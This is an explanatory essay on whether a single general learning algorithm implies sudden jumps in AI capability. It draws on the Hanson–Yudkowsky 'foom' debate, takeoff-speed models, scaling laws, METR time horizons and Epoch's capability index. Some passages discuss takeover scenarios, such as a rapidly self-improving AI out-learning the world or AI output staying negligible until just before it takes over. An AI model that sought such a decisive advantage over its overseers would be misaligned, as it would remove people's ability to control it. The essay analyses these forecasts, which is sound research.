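# Does a unified cognitive architecture imply sudden jumps in AI capability?

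## The argument from one general algorithm to a sudden jump

The unified-architecture view holds that one general learning or reasoning algorithm accounts for most of the ability in every domain of thought, from proving theorems to running a shop. The rival view holds that general ability is a bundle of many separate, specialised skills. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often use these views to predict how AI will arrive. They reason that if intelligence is one algorithm, AI ability will jump when somebody finds it, whereas if intelligence is a bundle of skills, AI will improve gradually as researchers add one skill after another.

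The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at that work, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Writers define these terms differently. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, reserves the name AGI for systems that could, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human intervention. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean something less capable. Takeoff looks longer under their definition because a less capable AGI has further to go to reach superintelligence.

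Today's leading AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve the system's performance on examples or practice tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

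### The inference as people usually draw it

The research group AI Impacts calls the argument for a jump the "one algorithm" argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its review of reasons to expect sudden progress. According to this argument, a simple technology should take only a few steps to discover, perhaps only one. If the technology is also very valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some measure that people care about. Intelligence is clearly valuable, so if it is also simple, its discovery should produce a sudden jump.

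AI Impacts gives a few reasons to think the general algorithm is simple, including that evolution seems to have found human intelligence fairly quickly and that the mental skills needed to play the board game Go may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. The group still finds the argument for a sudden jump weak, because people have invented many simple things before and sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology. Researchers may also already have the algorithm and lack only enough hardware to run it, in which case no discovery would remain to cause a jump.

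If general ability is a bundle of separate skills, it should rise gradually, for mostly arithmetic reasons. Suppose it is the average score on a thousand unrelated skills. A breakthrough that takes one skill from zero to perfect raises the average by 0.1 percentage points, so a sudden rise of a third of the scale would take more than three hundred such breakthroughs at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue similarly that research progress in general varies less when it is the sum of many contributions that do not rise and fall together, because their ups and downs partly cancel.

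### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Byrnes

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They debated it again live in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast and local rise, in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything else around within weeks or even hours. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Both thought the scenario was worth studying.

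In the live debate, Hanson compared intelligence to the "betterness" of New York City, which comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine that somebody can design and build to perform a function. Hanson wrote afterwards that the main question was whether large, powerful insights into the general design of a mind remain to be discovered. If many do, and if a mind must be rebuilt to use each one, then a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before any rival does, and so on until that AI out-learns the rest of the world. Hanson thought such insights were rare. He argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky pointed to the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests,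 and to the enormous difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have a similar overall structure.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what Go programs show. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a single neural network and reached a superhuman level after three days of play against itself, without human games or the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He took this as evidence that a good architecture can beat accumulated content. Hanson had already offered a reply of sorts when he discussed an earlier Go program in *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that AGI means competence at nearly all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, a range closer to a nation's than to a firm's, so lumpy gains in one game are weak evidence about AGI.

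Hanson's objection about breadth is somewhat weaker now than when he made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later under Yudkowsky's essay, thought much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a very simple off-the-shelf architecture with a great deal of compute beat many more specialised algorithms. Language models cover many tasks, but that doesn't show whether they gained that breadth in a jump.

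Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) set architecture aside and argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, he argued, and that system will already transform the world. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the 2008 debate as the prelude to theirs. In 2025 Byrnes returned to the algorithm, arguing that intelligence has a simple core that language models lack. Once a system built around that core begins to look relevant to AGI, he argued, superintelligence will follow in zero to two years, even without AI improving itself. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from today's language models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan adopts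 "approximate continuity" as a working assumption.

### What "unified" can mean

The claim that intelligence is unified can mean that one learning algorithm acquires every skill, that one trained system performs many tasks, that the algorithm has a short description, or that researchers will discover it in a few steps. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on the dispute, lists several such framings (few big insights, simplicity, intelligibility, one technology versus an umbrella term) and raises the question of whether they are all the same. They are different, because in ordinary cases one can be true while another is false.

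One learning algorithm can produce many different trained systems. Byrnes describes humanity as eight billion copies of basically one brain design, each of which can work out a new trade for itself. On that account, a surgeon and an airline pilot share a learning algorithm, but neither could do the other's job without further training. Similarly, DeepMind used a single method, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to master Go, chess and shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

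An operating system with its usual tools is the reverse case. It is one product that covers a huge range of tasks, yet large teams write it as a great many unrelated routines, with no general algorithm at its core. Hanson uses this example to show what broadly capable software normally looks like.

A short description is a different matter, because a short recipe can produce something much longer. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, which *Secret sauce for intelligence* gives as an upper limit on how much an AI of human ability would need built in from the start. Adults know a great deal that is not in the genome, such as a language, the layout of their neighbourhood, or what they learned in a law degree. Similarly, a compact training program can produce a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. So the learner may be simple even if what it has learned is not,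 and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

A design that is short to describe can also take many steps to discover. AlphaGo Zero was the simplest and strongest program in its line. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions; AlphaGo Zero merged them and dropped the hand-crafted features and the training on human games. DeepMind reached this simple design last, after building more complicated programs that already played very well. Designs often develop this way, and someone who saw only the final version would guess wrongly about how it was reached.

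Brain emulation shows that a few steps can also lead to a system with no short description. An emulation would be a working software copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning the original in fine detail. Hanson thought this was a more likely path to machine intelligence than writing a mind by hand. Engineers who succeeded would gain human-level ability more or less all at once, by copying trillions of connections that nobody understood. A person could believe that the brain is a messy collection of special-purpose parts and still expect emulation to arrive abruptly.

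### Lumps in tasks and lumps in innovation

Hanson drew a related distinction in 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to a report by the technologist Eric Drexler. Drexler had argued that advanced AI could take the form of many narrow services instead of one all-purpose agent. Hanson noticed that this resembled his own old argument against Yudkowsky but concerned a different kind of lump. Drexler was writing about lumps in tasks, meaning how wide a set of jobs a single system does because splitting them up would be inefficient. Hanson had been writing about lumps in innovation, meaning how much progress arrives in one advance.

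Economists who study firms call the question about tasks "make or buy". A company keeps an activity in-house when it must coordinate it closely with its main business, and otherwise buys it from someone else. Hanson expects similar forces to keep AI services fairly small. His critics expect the opposite. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, thinks that systems that learn a task end to end tend to beat systems that people assemble from parts, so a single agent would outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody can make one. Shah also expects the services to come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less compute.

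Lumps in tasks and lumps in innovation can occur separately. An operating system performs a big lump of tasks but is made of countless small innovations, while a Go program can embody a big lump of innovation and perform only one task. The success of broad language models is evidence for lumps in tasks, because it suggests that one system can economically do what many separate programs used to do. But the predicted jump depends on lumps in innovation. A firm could build a single all-purpose agent through ten thousand modest improvements, so the agent's breadth at release would not show how large the steps behind it were.

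### What "sudden" can mean

"Sudden" is at least as ambiguous. It can refer to a break in a trend, a short calendar time, one project's lead over all the others, or an abrupt effect on the wider world.

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity, or break in a trend, as a technological advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of past progress would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, if the best chess program has long gained 20 rating points a year, a new program rated 140 points higher is a jump of seven years. In a real list of computer chess ratings, AI Impacts found an advance in 2007 worth a bit over five years.

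How many years of progress an advance represents depends on how one extends the old trend, and AI Impacts leaves that to judgement. Suppose a measure has doubled every year, from 50 to 100 to 200, and one advance takes it straight to 800. That is two years of progress if the doubling is extended, but six if the last year's gain of 100 is extended in a straight line. The choice of measure matters too. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is unimportant. AI Impacts therefore handles measures that start from zero separately. "The number of AGIs in existence" is such a measure, so its first increase would not be evidence of a jump in ability.

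How quickly AI advances in calendar time is a separate question from whether it breaks a trend. The chess advance of 2007 broke a trend but did not change the wider world. Yudkowsky's foom takes weeks or hours. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled what many people call a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with foom. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he forecasts about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within another year.

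Much of the quarrel between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether one project would pull ahead of the rest. The motion they debated in 2011 was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson opposed the motion but agreed that growth could become very fast, for example through emulated brains that run twenty times faster than human ones. If every team can make them at about the same cost, the whole economy speeds up and no team gains an edge. Smooth progress can also produce a lead. Cotra points out that a six-month head start might mean centuries' worth of better weapons if progress is fast enough by then. If each calendar year brings two hundred years of progress at the old rate, a project that is six months ahead has a lead of a hundred such years.

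The usual measure of the effect on the wider world is a test that Christiano proposed in *Takeoff speeds*. A takeoff counts as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth about six times faster than 3% a year, with still faster growth soon afterwards.

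Some writers doubt that output is a good gauge of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop slowly and still fail the test for a slow takeoff, because its share of the economy stays negligible until just before it takes over. A comment on the essay gives an example in which total output is human output plus AI output, AI is a perfect substitute for people, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 1/8. The total has risen by about 12%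 in the preceding four years, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. Both curves are smooth, and the test separates them by the growth rate of AI output.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. In her sketch of a fast takeoff, AI improves rapidly inside the companies while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. She notes that the AI's own ability would climb rapidly but smoothly over the same period. Engineers with access to the internal scores would have seen this climb, but the change would come as a shock to outsiders.

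### How progress can be continuous and still very fast

Continuity relates two quantities, such as AI ability and compute, and people who disagree about it often have different quantities in mind. Google DeepMind's researchers explicitly assume that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. They don't assume that it will rise smoothly over calendar time.

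Write ability as *A* = *f*(*x*), where *x* stands for the inputs, and let the inputs grow with time *t*. The speed of progress on the calendar is then

d*A*/d*t* = *f* ′(*x*) · d*x*/d*t*.

A jump relative to inputs is a break in *f*, where a little more compute or research suddenly produces much more ability. Progress can be fast in calendar time without a break in *f* if the inputs grow quickly. Suppose each fourfold increase in compute produces as much progress as a year did at the old rate. If compute quadruples once a year, ability advances by one year's worth of progress per year. If compute began to quadruple every month, ability would advance by twelve years' worth per year, even though each quadrupling would still add the same amount.

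Research effort is an input too, and AI that does AI research would add to it. Google DeepMind's researchers see a significant chance that such automation would look like a large jump in calendar time, but they still count it as continuous because the extra ability comes from extra research. AI Impacts treats feedback loops similarly. Each turn of the loop goes only a little faster than the last, so strictly there is no discontinuity, but a loop that sped up enough would look much like one from outside. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still dangerous to ski.

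If capability increases continuously with inputs, a safety team can test its methods on each generation of models and expect the next one to be recognisably similar, even if it arrives in a fortnight. Google DeepMind's approach relies on this continuity. The team would still have less time to think, so Google DeepMind expects to need AI help with the safety work.

### Four combinations

The usual inference is strongest when "unified" means that discovery takes few steps and "sudden" means a break in a trend. It is then nearly a tautology, because a very large gain that comes in one step is a jump, and the only difficulty is showing that the gain will come in one step. With the other meanings, the connection is much looser. Even if one learning algorithm underlies every skill, its early versions could be good or bad, and people could improve them quickly or slowly.

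Both views of architecture are consistent with both sudden and gradual progress, which gives four combinations. In Byrnes's picture, the architecture is unified and progress is sudden, because superhuman ability follows almost at once when researchers find a missing algorithm. Progress could instead be gradual under a unified architecture if researchers already have the general method and improve it by adding compute and data and removing inefficiencies one by one. Hanson describes a bundle of skills that improves gradually, like a city that gets better in many places and has no single source of its quality. A bundle can also produce a jump. If a job needs twenty skills and a machine has nineteen, it may be unable to do the job at all until it gains the twentieth, even if that skill is a simple one.

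## How a single general algorithm can improve gradually

A learning algorithm can stay the same while the systems it produces keep improving, because a system's abilities also depend on how much data the algorithm gets, how large a model it trains and how long it runs.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its internal numbers, called parameters, start out random. The training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this for up to trillions of tokens. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT does this in about 600 lines of code and can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

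In 2020, OpenAI ran something close to a controlled experiment on this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.) describes training eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose smoothly with size, though a few abilities, such as arithmetic, appeared more abruptly. The largest model needed more chips and engineering than the smallest, but it did not need a new principle of learning.

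AI Impacts gives a reason to expect gradual gains from hardware. If adding hardware is a cheap way to make a system much better, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. Hardware would cause a jump only if developers suddenly became able to use much more of it.

### The general-purpose computer

The computer is an example from outside AI. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other calculating machine, given the right instructions. Few technologies are more unified, since one design can handle payroll, weather forecasts and chess. In June 1948 the Manchester Baby, a small test machine, became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory, as nearly all computers have done since. Its first program searched for the largest factor of a number and took 52 minutes to perform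 about 3.5 million operations, which would take one core of a modern processor about a thousandth of a second.

Most of the improvement came from better parts. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, put many transistors on one chip, and then doubled the number on a chip about every two years for decades. The 1948 design could in principle run any program, given enough memory and time, but the Baby had room for only 32 short lines of instructions and data. Computers became useful for more things as memory and speed grew.

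Computing speed had jumped sharply a few years earlier because of vacuum tubes, not the stored-program design. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used tubes instead of moving parts and was roughly a thousand times faster than the electromechanical calculators of its day. Its operators originally programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches. The Baby, which used the stored-program design, was slower than ENIAC.

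The comparison with AI is imperfect. People had to write software for each new thing a computer did, which may have slowed the computer's effects on the world. A learning algorithm gets new abilities from data, so it might spread faster.

### Scaling laws

For AI, researchers describe gradual improvement with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. A common form for compute is

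*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*α*).

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and *C* is the compute used to train it. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because a writer's next word cannot be predicted with certainty. The rest is the reducible error. The constant *a* sets its size at a given level of compute, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

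Suppose *α* is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, as estimated in a source cited by Google DeepMind, the reducible error falls by about 7% a year and halves in ten years. The curve has no jumps. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by the same proportion, although each one takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

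*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made such curves famous. It used a simpler formula without *E* and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, and some of its trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted a formula that treats model size and data separately. The formula implied that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same learning algorithm and the same training compute as the company's earlier Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and learned from more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher because of this different division of compute.

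Scaling laws describe prediction error much better than they describe success at particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that small models' scores on a task predicted larger models' scores in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the shape of the scaling curve. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, seems to follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that performance rises in an S-shape and levels off at a ceiling that depends partly on the training recipe.

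Prediction error can therefore fall smoothly while the abilities people care about follow a different pattern. Researchers have to measure those abilities directly to find out how they have changed.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Task length is counted in human working time and indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

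METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success. If *h* is the system's horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve can be written

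*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *β* were 1, the system would have an 80% chance at a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance at one four times as long.

The averages don't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

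Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since picked up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months.

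That is a big acceleration, but it built up over many releases and disappointed some people who had expected a jump. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell almost two doublings short. By then, several companies had trained models much bigger than GPT-4, and none of those runs had produced a very large jump.

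The best-documented candidate for a jump on METR's plot since then is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. If the horizon doubles every four months, that increase should take about five months, so Opus 4.6 arrived about two and a half months early. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from about two months late to about a year early. According to Understanding AI, the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the test suite, which left METR with too few failures to locate the model's limit.

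Claude Mythos Preview is even harder to place. When METR added an early version in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz rejects this reading because of the unreleased models covered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

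Apparent jumps on the plot also depend on measuring difficulty by human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a small gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, would be much harder.

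The growth rate is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much better evidence about several years of progress than about whether one release was a jump.

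Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and AI is weaker at tasks that don't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. There is no comparably long record for such tasks, so nobody knows whether AI has improved smoothly at them.

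### Epoch's capabilities index

The research organisation Epoch AI measures a wider range of abilities. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. It draws on Epoch AI's collection of more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. The index works a bit like an IQ test, in that it estimates one underlying ability from performance on many tasks. Each model has an ability *A*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The expected score is

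1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the tests that challenged the old model are too easy for the new one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

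In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has since risen in a nearly straight line by about 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without this training. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, which fits METR's recent figures fairly well.

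The recent trend rises by about 0.27 points a week, so a model's distance from the line can be converted into time. The table shows this conversion for some models that set records in 2025 and 2026, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 5 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
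| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | 4 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |

No model that Epoch AI scored between January 2025 and August 2026 was more than about six weeks ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro's six-week lead may be noise, since the 90% interval for its score (159.0 to 164.9) includes the trend value. By mid-August 2026, the best score was about seven weeks behind the trend.

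These figures somewhat exaggerate how smooth progress has been. Epoch AI fitted the line to the same record-setting models, which keeps their distances from it small. An index that pools dozens of tests also evens out a sudden gain on any one of them. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, so some scores overstate what a model can do.

However, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 broke the older trend. On that trend, the top score in mid-December 2024 should have been about 134.3. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, which was about 16 months ahead at the old rate of progress and well above the range that Epoch AI's method gives for the next model. A smaller model, o1-mini, had been nearly eight months ahead in September, so the lead built up over about three months. The jump was much smaller than the jumps of more than about ten years of progress that AI Impacts says are rare in the history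 of technology. It may also have been narrower than the index suggests. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability had sped up at around this time, but most of its evidence came from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

Progress can still look uneven from one release to the next when the overall trend is steady. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index when it came out in March 2023, and no other model beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a record run at the top of the index. Someone who followed only the leading model would have seen one big advance followed by a long pause.

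As far as outsiders know, nearly all the leading models in these data are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. They learn first by predicting text and then through reinforcement learning. This general method has improved for years across many subjects, and its largest clear break on Epoch AI's index equaled less than a year and a half of progress. That is a counterexample to the claim that a unified architecture must produce sudden progress, though an imperfect one, because companies also made many small changes to their data, software and training recipes. Hanson could reasonably describe much of that as the accumulation of small innovations he had predicted.

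### When a different algorithm takes over

Byrnes thinks that language models lack the core of intelligence, so he considers their steady progress irrelevant to whether AI capability will jump. On his view, the trend would continue until somebody found the missing algorithm, and it could not be used to predict what came next. Similarly, years of data on electromechanical calculators would not have predicted the speed of ENIAC.

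He is right that we cannot assume a scaling law for one method holds for another, since a new method would have its own values of *a* and *α*. But the formula helps show how large an improvement must be to count as a big jump. Suppose a new method needs only a tenth of the compute to reach any given level of error. If compute has been growing fourfold a year, that improvement equals about 20 months of progress. Needing only a thousandth of the compute equals five years. A ten-year jump would require a method about a million times as efficient as the old one.

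A new method could also have a larger exponent, and its advantage would then grow with scale. For example, if an old method with *α* = 0.05 and a new one with *α* = 0.10 have the same reducible error when compute is small, a millionfold increase in compute halves the old method's error and cuts the new method's to a quarter. The old method would need another millionfold increase to reach a quarter.

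Something like this seems to have happened the last time the dominant architecture changed. Before transformers, many leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds at several scales and found that transformers had the better exponent. They attribute most of the training-efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to this change. But the advantage was smaller at the scales researchers could afford in 2017, and it grew as they trained larger models.

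Whether a change of algorithm looks like a jump therefore depends partly on how much compute people use when they first try the new one. They see its advantage widen gradually if they start with small models and scale up, but they see the whole advantage at once if they first run it at a scale a million times larger. Nobody had the hardware to do that with a transformer in 2017, but the developers of a successor could use the data centres that companies have already built for language models.

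## How a collection of separate skills can produce a jump

The case for gradual progress under the bundle view rests on measuring ability as an average over many skills, which no single advance can move far. An average is a good measure when a weakness in one skill lowers overall performance by only that skill's share of the total, but sometimes the weakness does much more damage. For example, a driver who stops at only one red light in ten is unemployable, even if they navigate perfectly and park well.

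### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

Suppose a task has ten components, each of which works with some probability, and the task fails if any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten reliabilities:

*P* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₀.

With nine components at 0.99 and one at 0.1, *P* is about 0.09. If the weak component improves to 0.99, *P* rises to about 0.90. The success rate on whole tasks rises about tenfold, even though the components' average reliability rises only from 0.90 to 0.99.

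Components are complements if each must work for the others to be of use. They are substitutes if strength in one makes up for weakness in another, like the marks in an exam where only the total counts. Improving a substitute by a given amount adds the same amount whenever it happens, but the gain from improving a complement depends on how good the other components already are. If the other nine components are at 0.5, improving the tenth from 0.1 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from about 0.02% to 0.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the other nine are at 0.99, the same improvement adds more than 400 times as much.

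An average score can hide a weak skill. Suppose an AI model sees poorly but does everything else well. It could still get a high mark on an exam of separate questions if only a few of them include pictures. Poor sight would lower its performance far more in a job that requires sight at every step.

Complements alone don't produce a jump, however. With nine components fixed at 0.99, *P* is 0.91 times the reliability of the tenth. If the tenth takes ten years to improve from 0.1 to 0.99, the chance of success rises over the same ten years. If all ten improve together, the chance of success rises steeply but continuously, from 0.11 when each is at 0.8 to 0.35 at 0.9 and 0.90 at 0.99. A jump requires the premise that the last component improves suddenly. The argument from one algorithm depends on a similar premise, that researchers will find the algorithm in one or a few steps.

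Some tasks follow a stricter rule, in which output equals that of the weakest component. Suppose one component scores 10 out of 100, another scores 30, and the rest score 90. A breakthrough that takes the weakest from 10 to 90 raises output only to 30. Output can make a big jump only if every other component is already far ahead. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this rule to research, where progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing up and coordinating the work. A company that gained a million AI researchers overnight would benefit only from as many as it could coordinate.

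A general algorithm can also be one of the components, and *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that progress could still be continuous if hardware were scarcer than the algorithm.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use similar arithmetic to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to AI in science. If machines do a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most

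1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if machines take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | no limit |

Suppose a laboratory hands one percentage point of its work each month to machines that work 1,000 times faster than people. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the laboratory's speed. It works ten times faster than at the start after seven and a half years, 91 times faster after eight and a quarter, and 1,000 times faster one month later. Automating the last 1% therefore multiplies its speed by 11. Until that last month, making the machines even faster would have achieved very little.

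Full automation looks like a sudden jump here only because the last percentage point of the work is automated in a single month. That last component can usually be divided into smaller parts. If the laboratory instead halves the remaining human work every year, its speed grows exponentially without a jump, roughly doubling every year until it approaches the 1,000-fold limit.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If a laboratory could think very quickly but its experiments were still slow, it would probably choose its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Partial automation would then help more than the table shows, and the final step would add less.

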